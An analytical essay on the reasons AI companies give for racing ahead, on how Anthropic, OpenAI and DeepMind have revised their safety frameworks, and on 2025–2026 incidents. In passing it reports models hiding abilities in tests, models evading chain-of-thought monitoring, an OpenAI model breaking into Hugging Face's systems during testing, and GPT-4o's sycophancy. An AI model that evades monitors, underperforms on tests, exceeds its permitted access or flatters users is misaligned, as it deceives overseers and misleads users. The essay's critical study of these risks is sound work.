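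We could test the plant manager's reason for ignoring the broken tank alarm by asking whether he would change his decision if it turned out to be false. Companies rarely answer that question, but three signs would make us suspect an excuse:

- people began giving the reason only after they had decided
- it would let them go ahead however great the danger was
- no evidence could make them give it up

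None of these signs proves that a reason is wrong. A reason given late, for example, may still be good, because circumstances may have changed.

### Someone else will build it

Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". In January 2026 Amodei described humanity as entering a turbulent and inevitable "rite of passage", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Elon Musk had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons before he started his own AI company. In June 2025 he said he had put off working on AI until he realised that it was coming whether or not he took part. "So you can either be a spectator or a participant," he said, adding that he would rather participate.

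If a danger will exist whatever one company does, that company protects nobody by staying out and may leave the work to less careful people. Musk's remark leaves out the point about less careful people, so he explains why he would rather take part but not how his taking part makes anyone safer. He added that AI would most likely be good, but that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. By that reasoning, almost any project would be acceptable as long as somebody else was already working on it.

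The full argument depends on how likely a rival is to release its model if we hold back ours. Suppose that our new model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the rival's has a 12 per cent chance, and the rival will drop its plans if we release ours. If we release, the total risk is 10 per cent. If we hold back, it is 12 per cent multiplied by the chance that the rival releases anyway.

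| Chance that the rival releases if we hold back | Total risk if we hold back | Compared with releasing ours (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | Higher |
| 90% | 10.8% | Higher |
| 83.3% | 10% | The same |
| 80% | 9.6% | Lower |
| 50% | 6% | Lower |

Holding back raises the total risk if the rival is 90 per cent likely to go ahead, but lowers it if the likelihood is 80 per cent. Nobody can estimate a competitor's intentions that precisely, and the people making the estimate work for a company that wants to release its model. They also have to estimate how dangerous the rival's model is. If that model's risk is 11 per cent instead of 12, holding back is safer even when the rival is 90 per cent likely to release it.

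The example also assumes that our release replaces the rival's, but AI companies usually sell competing models side by side. If the rival is 90 per cent likely to release whatever we do, and the two risks are independent, the total risk is 19.7 per cent if we release and 10.8 per cent if we hold back. To lower the total risk, our release would have to cut the chance of the rival's release from 90 per cent to about 7 per cent. Being a little more careful than a rival is therefore a poor reason to release a dangerous model, unless doing so stops the rival from releasing its own.

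The rival can also make the same calculation about the first company. If each company thinks its own model carries the 10 per cent risk, both will release, and each will confirm the other's prediction. A company that relied on this argument honestly could say in advance how likely a rival's release would have to be to justify its own, and what evidence would make it lower its estimate. Neither Altman nor Musk did so in these remarks.

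### Whether there is a race to win

Many developers describe their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by going fast whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they all slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes it the same way. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, disputes the claim that each company does better by going fast. She writes that the companies are certainly racing, but that this doesn't mean racing is in their interest, just as a group of champions may play chess very hard in a place where all the prizes are for checkers.

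Grace pictures several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies do the same. Some horses may contain treasure and others enemy soldiers. A city doesn't become safer by getting the largest horse in first. She thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and not even trying to persuade competitors to slow down.

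Her argument works best for AI that nobody can control, since the company that builds it would be among the victims. It is weaker for ordinary products, because a company can make a lot of money by being the first to release a reasonably safe model. The case for racing is therefore weakest for dangerous models, which most need justifying.

The philosopher Leonard Dung and a co-author make a similar case about countries. They argue that supporters of racing underestimate its dangers, which include nuclear instability and less effective safety research. They also question whether the winner could dominate the losers, and think that international cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would secure most of the benefits at much lower risk. Their conclusion depends on whether countries can reach an agreement and check that others keep it, which is what supporters of racing doubt most.

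Those doubts are usually about China. Anthropic has stated that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, when parents ask engineers why they are building something so dangerous, the engineers now answer that otherwise China will do it first. People didn't say this when OpenAI began, and Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the engineers chose the answer because it sounded like a justification. The timing suggests that China was not the original motive. But Chinese developers have been closing the gap, so competition with China could be a better reason now than in 2015.

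We can learn more from how a developer reacts to the size of the lead. Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. But a large lead could also be a reason to slow down, because it leaves time to spare. A developer who hurries both when the lead is small, because China is close, and when it is large, because it is worth protecting, will never find a reason to slow down. Amodei has at least partly avoided this. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises Amodei’s position as being that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

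### It is safer if careful people lead

Häggström points out that distrust led to the founding of one leading AI company after another. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but didn't trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI didn't trust OpenAI. This reason passes the test of timing because it led people to start the companies. But each new company also added a competitor, and they can't all be more careful than the rest.

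Amodei has given the most developed version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

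The argument works only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and the rivals copy its care. The benefit must also outweigh any harm from speeding up the field, and Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates it. He also concedes in a footnote that a company can set a good example from behind, though less powerfully. The case for leading therefore depends on how much influence a company would lose by not being first.

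There is some evidence that AI developers copy each other's safety commitments. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists with access much like an employee's. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz, writing in December, praised both commitments but reported that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised.

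Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy. It is hard to see what record would have counted against the strategy, because nobody can observe the AI industry without Anthropic in it. By September he was also writing that AI progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, and that Anthropic had had incidents of the same kind as OpenAI's, though less severe. He took this as a reason for the whole industry to slow down, but a critic could equally take it as evidence that the strategy had helped create the problem.

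### Safety research needs the strongest models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei rejected earlier proposals for a pause, arguing that researchers can't study how a model deceives people until there is a model capable of deceiving them. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 to study the risks would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) supports the general claim with better evidence than an analogy. He gives two examples of safety methods that came out of general progress in AI. One is training a model on people's judgements of its answers, and the other is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Such monitoring became possible only once OpenAI had built models that reason in words.

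But Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less as its models improve, because they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing their reasoning down. More capable models can therefore take away safety tools as well as provide them. The two examples show that some safety research needed stronger models than existed at the time, but they don't show that the next model will always be worth its risk.

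In 2023, Amodei's reason for not slowing down was that models were too weak for safety researchers to learn from. Researchers could justify every future model this way if they never stopped making the argument, but Amodei has stopped. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" for safety researchers, and concludes that another year or two before models become critically powerful would be very valuable. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would use the time for alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), testing and better operations. His support for slowing down in 2026 is what we would expect if his 2023 reason was genuine.

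Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence. As models become better at breaking into computers, defenders will need powerful AI to find the weaknesses first and to stop rogue AI agents. This works only if defenders get the models and use them to repair systems before attackers have anything comparable. The argument could also justify training indefinitely, because each stronger model creates a danger that another model might help defend against. Pachocki himself warns that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness", but he doesn't say how OpenAI would know when it had become one.

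### Releasing models in steps has worked so far

Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* quotes Altman writing in February 2023 that OpenAI wanted to learn by releasing less powerful versions of the technology, so that people would not have only "one shot to get it right". In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, Brockman said the company needed to see its technology in real use to develop it further. His reason is as much about making products better as making them safer.

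Engineers often introduce new technology in stages, which is sensible because people discover small faults before large ones and have time to adapt. But this works only if the danger grows gradually, faults show up before the next release, and the company is willing to stop when it finds them.

Häggström accepts that no release so far has caused a society-wide disaster, but he thinks this is mainly because the models are not yet capable enough. He also doubts that tests would reveal when that changes. No test can cover every situation a model will face, and a sufficiently clever model could hide its abilities during testing. The staff who run the tests are also exposed to the model before anyone knows whether it is safe. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human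 help, and that more research was needed to understand these risks.

A run of safe releases is weak evidence that the next one will be safe, for the same reason that a run of safe shuttle flights was. By the rule of three, 30 releases without a catastrophe would still be compatible with a risk of about 10 per cent per release. The record is an even poorer guide to the next model if that model can do things no earlier one could, just as 24 warmer launches were a poor guide to how the O-rings would behave in the cold.

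Small risks also add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continuing to develop AI. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 of them, even though each release had met the standard. A developer who is serious about releasing AI in steps therefore needs a limit on the total risk of the series, and has to give bad results as much weight as good ones when deciding on the next release.

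### Delay costs lives

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable 50 years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. People who die waiting for a cure are victims of delay, and a safety argument that ignores them is incomplete.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, so that a one-year delay would mean 10 million more deaths. A 0.125 per cent chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive also amounts to 10 million deaths on average. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. For someone who puts that risk at 2 per cent, the highest Aaronson would accept, the delay has to remove only a sixteenth of it.

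Häggström points out that averages like this can mislead when the probability is tiny, but 2 per cent isn't tiny. A better objection is that a delay may not lower the risk. If one company waits and its rivals don't, patients could lose a year of better medicine and the world might be no safer. The argument from lives therefore depends heavily on the claim that somebody else will build AI anyway.

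Counting the deaths that waiting would cause becomes an excuse when people leave out the deaths that hurrying might cause. Amodei counts both and concludes that the industry should slow down.

### The odds are good

In a 2023 interview, Amodei put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. He added that this left a 75 to 90 per cent chance of everything going fine.

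Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with bridge building, where engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times as high, and the risk is to all of civilisation. They think AI researchers have exchanged such numbers so often that a double-digit risk of disaster now sounds normal to them.

They give anaesthetists as a precedent. For more than two decades from the 1950s, between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000 died from anaesthesia. Anaesthetists studied safety throughout that time, but they thought their record was good because they compared it with the higher rates of harm in surgery. Simple monitoring standards in the 1980s then cut the death rate about a hundredfold. The anaesthetists' main mistake was their choice of comparison, and AI researchers could make the same mistake if they compare their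 own estimate of disaster with a colleague's.

The comparison with bridges has limits, because a town can usually manage without a particular bridge. Aaronson accepts a 2 per cent risk partly because AI might help to prevent other dangers that could also wipe out humanity. But anyone who argues this way also has to estimate those other dangers, which would have to be very large to justify a risk of 10 to 25 per cent.

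Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some executives don't really believe their own figures, because the executives discuss them without apparent horror. They acknowledge that this is a guess. A calm manner is poor evidence of what anyone believes. The executives' calm would fit what Dillon and Tinsley found in their Mars rover study, where people could know the odds of damage and still feel safe.

In a November 2026 essay, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. This is a fair correction, but if the odds depend on the developer's choices, good odds are not themselves a reason to go ahead. Amodei needs to explain which choices have lowered the risk, and by how much. Mowshowitz complains that the essay gives no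 grounds for believing that Anthropic can build AI safely. Without such grounds, almost nothing short of a catastrophe could prove the risk estimate wrong.

Even an accurate estimate of the risk wouldn't settle who may accept it. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge as it opens, saving five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike AI developers, the driver asks the people he would put at risk. Häggström recognises that giving every person on Earth a veto would stop almost all large projects, so he argues for democratic consent instead, and thinks developers should have to show before release that the risk is small.

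### Asking for a slowdown while staying at the frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted 1,224 the next day. The signatories wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. They wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*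 points out.

The letter is some evidence that the signatories mean what they say about the race. Someone who uses competitors as an excuse to do what he wants has little reason to ask a government to restrain everybody. But signing required very little of the companies. The letter didn't commit any of them to slowing down, and it put off the decision until somebody had built the tools.

In his essay of 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, because this was the only way to stay at the frontier. The same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays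 of work for every human workday, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026).

Pachocki's position is consistent if a single company can't slow the field by itself. He says that speeding up is where the current path leads, but that it may not be the right choice for researchers as a whole. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models that September, and had moved between 5 and 10 per cent of its computing power away from training. But in an MIT Technology Review interview quoted by the newsletter AI Central, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, ruled out harming the company by taking it "far off the frontier". If OpenAI insists on staying near the frontier, it can slow down only as far as its competitors do, whatever it learns about the danger.

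Amodei's essay of September went further than the employees' letter by calling for a slower pace straight away. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

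Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. That step makes the company's conduct easier to check but does not slow its research. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting model training.

In their replies, the companies were more willing to cooperate than the race argument assumes, at least in words, and the governments less so. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development, and Musk endorsed the call. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman had told his staff that week that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps with other companies, but that some might refuse, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). President Trump rejected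 a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed to sell shares to the public, so some readers dismissed the essay as marketing. Both companies do benefit from appearing careful while they stay ahead, but Amodei's argument isn't weaker just because his company might profit from it.

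In November Amodei still held that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz asked whether he would support an indefinite pause if it bound everyone, including China. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, so if Amodei still opposed it, the benefits and his confidence in safety would have to justify going ahead by themselves.

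Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A commitment like this distinguishes a reason from an excuse, but he didn't say what evidence would change his mind. Outsiders could check such a promise only if the company wrote down beforehand what would make it stop, and didn't change the wording later.

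## How AI companies have revised their safety commitments

A company's promise to stop means little if the company can change the terms when it would have to stop. AI companies put such promises in their safety frameworks, which they often revise. Anthropic alone published eight revisions of its framework between October 2024 and July 2026. A company may revise a rule because it has learned something or because the rule has become inconvenient, and Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell which.

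### Telling learning from normalisation

From the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters, Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms that they also see in AI companies:

- **Production pressure:** a safety test that finds a problem can delay a release while rivals carry on, so staff come to see safety work as an obstacle.
- **False assurance from past success:** when a model passes its tests and people use it without a disaster, the company trusts both the model and the tests more next time.
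- **Structural secrecy:** safety researchers and the people who decide on releases work in different parts of the company, so warnings may not reach or influence the decision.
- **Erosion of independent oversight:** the companies run their own tests, and most people with the expertise to check the results work for them.

The evidence for the last two is weaker. For structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned and complained that their company put products first. But if managers heard a warning and chose the product anyway, the problem was pressure rather than missing information. "Erosion" implies that oversight was once stronger, as it was in aviation, but AI companies have mostly policed themselves from the start.

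Barkett and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect. Engineers could measure the damage to an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning. AI companies also discuss their risks much more openly than NASA or Boeing did. The most serious limit is that resignations and weakened policies are as consistent with honest learning as with normalisation.

Their test is to look at what comes before each revision and what the revision changes. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch, and should make procedures more permissive and entrench clauses about competitors. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and should qualify or strengthen capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs more safeguards. "Qualify" is a weak point in the test, because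 a company that narrows a threshold to suit itself has also qualified it.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, if a model reached a certain level of ability, for example in helping people make biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

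When Anthropic first revised its safety policy, in October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of its own rules. It had finished a round of tests three days past a three-month deadline. It had replaced the tests named in the policy with others it thought were better. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, the tests could not establish the safety margin the policy required, which was equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic (2026) judged in its log of updates that the risk had been minimal each time.

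In three of the four cases, the new policy allowed what Anthropic had already done. It extended the testing deadline from three months to six, stopped naming particular tests and dropped the sixfold safety margin. In the fourth case, weak testing techniques, Anthropic left the rule alone and changed its practice by tracking the gaps. It explained that the short deadline had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones, and that nobody could yet predict safety margins reliably. Those are believable lessons from a first year, and Anthropic disclosed its lapses when it could have kept them private. But a three-day delay is a poor reason to double a deadline, and if nobody can predict the right margin reliably, that might be a reason to make it larger. The revision also tightened some rules by adding a threshold for models that could speed up AI research and requiring Anthropic to make a positive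 case that a model was still far from a dangerous level.

Two small changes followed in 2025, just before the third safety level, ASL-3, took effect for the first time. In March, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it needed them. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger from biological weapons was large numbers of people getting round the safeguards on a public model, and that a few dishonest employees made little difference. That argument may well be right, but it would have been just as right in October 2024, when Anthropic last clarified which attackers the standard covered. The company made the change eight days before it released Claude Opus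 4 under ASL-3.

### The end of the pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, ended the general pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which include the strictest safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

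Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not prove that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. The second reason was that governments had been slow to act on AI safety. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that it was not currently possible to protect a model from the most capable states. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would betray the purpose of the policy.

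Only the first reason is new information about the models, and it doesn't justify dropping the pledge. If a company can't tell whether its model is dangerous, it has more reason to keep a promise to be careful, and Anthropic says it applied the safeguards in unclear cases. The argument for dropping the pledge is the familiar one that if one careful company paused, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely. Anthropic therefore changed its policy because it expected a competitive event, a case that Barkett and colleagues' test doesn't cover.

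Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can largely automate AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model is handling the risk well, it will wait until it is at least as careful as they are. Neither promise covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a careless rival is close behind. In that situation, it would "strongly consider" pausing. In April 2026 it clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought fit, as it always had been, but the old policy had required it to pause.

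The new policy does make it harder to use the argument about rivals casually. If Anthropic justifies a seriously risky model by pointing to the risks others already impose, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what it did to seek regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the decision. Anthropic must also publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will try not to weaken one just because it can't meet it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached one goal almost three months early, when an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards did well enough in a comparison with outside bug hunters.

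### A threshold that keeps moving

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. One revision let the Trust demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Others changed the threshold for automated AI research. In March 2025, the lower of two such thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that level, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. The policy it published two weeks later had a single, higher threshold. To meet it, a model would have to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or AI would have to double the pace of progress. A new category for AI systems that could carry out sabotage covers some of the same danger at an earlier stage.

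In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the second condition. In the policy's example, computing power and better algorithms together improve models ninefold a year. Doubling that pace means fitting two years of progress into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and AI brought it back to ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace (3 × 3). Under the July wording this doesn't count, because overall progress is no faster than before.

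Anthropic explains that the threshold should detect AI improvement that feeds on itself and accelerates, which steady progress doesn't show. This makes sense for that purpose, but the same threshold also decides when a heavily redacted risk report must have outside review. Outsiders might want to check a company whose AI does that much of its research even if progress is steady.

The July revision also requires Anthropic to give the complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. The policy relies on employees to notice when a published report leaves out something important, and fewer of them can now do so. The same revision requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version.

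Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of the policy that November, shortly before it was due to go public. So the weaker policy still has some effect on the company.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a trial version of its framework in December 2023. Under that version, OpenAI rated each model's risk with safeguards in place as low, medium, high or critical, and could release only models rated medium or below. Under Version 2, published in April 2025, OpenAI first rates the model's ability, and can release a highly capable model if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

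OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the changes as a sharper focus on the most serious risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it meets all five criteria, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists as plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying it would address that risk through its rules for how people use its models. An early reader's review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to AI that might act against the company from inside. But the reviewer complained that the framework was not much of a commitment because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

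Version 2 also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. It argues that strict limits on one company do little good when the danger is already available elsewhere. This is true of some dangers, such as a recipe that anyone can already download, but less true of accidents, because a second dangerous model adds to the risk from the first.

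In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed what the framework obliges OpenAI to do. They sorted its provisions by whether they require, encourage, allow or forbid an action, and compared the risks it covers with a large catalogue of AI risks. They found that OpenAI asks for tests of only a small minority of these risks. The framework encourages the release of models with "medium" abilities in areas where OpenAI itself fears thousands of deaths, and it lets the chief executive release more dangerous ones. This is good evidence of how much OpenAI could do without breaking its rules, but not of what it does in practice, because a company can be more careful than its policy requires.

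### OpenAI's rewrite of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and another, Astra, seemed close to the critical level for hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now required continuous monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. OpenAI had not used it on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what that model could do.

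This is the clearest example of learning in any of the three companies' histories, because the new rule places a heavy burden on the company and addresses a fault that the incident exposed. OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the breach, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But tightening rules after a public embarrassment also protects a company's reputation, so even here the motive may have been mixed.

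On 28 September OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation. The requirement would put the burden of proof back on those who want to proceed. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to turn the practices into rules. The company's *Safety* page lists no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November. On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an outline of its precautions from training to release.

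### What came before each revision

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The February version recommended security levels for dangerous models but stated that DeepMind's use of its own safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. By early 2025, all three companies had added provisions about their competitors to their policies or were about to. Anthropic's policy had a similar provision in a footnote before its 2026 rewrite moved the subject to an appendix.

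| Date | Change | Direction | Main reason given | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Less frequent tests, no fixed safety margin, new AI research threshold | Mixed | Tests were rushed and soon out of date | Anthropic had fallen short of its rules |
| February 2025, DeepMind | Security recommendations, safeguards may depend on rivals | Mixed | Safeguards work only if all developers adopt them | A strong Chinese model two weeks earlier, an AI summit a week later |
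| March 2025, Anthropic | New weapons threshold, no advance definition of tests | Mixed | Abilities don't arrive in neat levels | Seven weeks before ASL-3 first applied |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Clause on rivals, persuasion dropped, more attention to safeguards | Mixed | Focus on the most severe risks | The day before the launch of its o3 model |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Less protection against insiders | Looser | Insiders add little risk | Eight days before ASL-3 first applied |
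| September 2025, DeepMind | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Tighter | Its own research on manipulation | None obvious |
| February 2026, Anthropic | No general pledge to pause, regular risk reports | Looser on stopping, tighter on reporting | One company can't limit the risk alone | Two weeks after it found a threshold hard to rule out |
| April 2026, Anthropic | Trust can demand outside review | Tighter | None in the changelog | None obvious |
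| July 2026, Anthropic | Narrower AI research threshold, complete reports to fewer staff, redactions disclosed | Mixed | Threshold hard to define, information sensitive | Internal discussion of the threshold |
| August 2026, OpenAI | Rewrite announced, continuous monitoring | Tighter | Models had outgrown the old rules | Hugging Face breach, Astra's hacking ability |

Several of the changes that loosened commitments most came shortly before a company's own model would have tested the old rule. This fits neither of the patterns that Barkett and colleagues predict. A powerful new model gives a company both information about safety and a product to sell. The timing looks bad because NASA moved its limits when damage reached them, but people also often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to apply it. The timing is most suspicious when the reason for a change was available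 much earlier, as it was for the change on insiders.

Companies make some changes to meet new legal requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation (OpenAI, 2026). A company can tighten its documents to comply with the law without having learned anything about its models.

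There are also too few revisions to show by counting whether rivals' launches prompt them. If rivals launched notable models at random, once every three weeks on average, there would be about a 76 per cent chance of at least one launch in the 30 days before any given date. Of a dozen revisions by three companies, about nine would then follow a rival's launch within a month even if the launches had no influence. All 12 would do so by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The real revisions are weaker evidence than those in this example, because one company published eight of them, including five in less than five months. A count also gives a minor clarification the same weight as the end of the pledge to pause.

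Anyone who classifies the revisions now knows what happened next, which can affect whether they think a revision strengthened or weakened a commitment and which event they think prompted it. DeepMind's February 2025 revision, for example, could be a response to competition from China or to the Paris summit, for which companies had promised to publish their frameworks. A fairer study would ask one group of readers to judge pairs of texts without dates or company names, and another to list the important events without seeing the texts, though many readers would still recognise the best-known passages.

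If a company still refused to bind itself after its reasons for refusing stopped being true, that would be better evidence of an excuse than the timing of any revision so far. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI called on leading developers to agree on capability thresholds and to prove that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. One purpose was to spare careful companies a commercial disadvantage. If their rivals accepted such limits and kept to them, Anthropic would lose its main reason for refusing a general pledge to pause, and OpenAI would no longer need its clause on competitors.

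## Release decisions and incidents at AI companies, 2025–2026

AI companies' actions are better evidence of how they treat warnings than their promises are. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that some of its testers had doubts about. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' computers during tests and training. Both companies also stopped work several times when they could have carried on. Much of what we know comes from the companies' own accounts, which are often frank, but which they wrote after they knew the outcomes.

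### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

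OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But none of the tests before launch measured it. The tests OpenAI did run mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the figures. It launched because of the users' response, and admits that this was "the wrong call".

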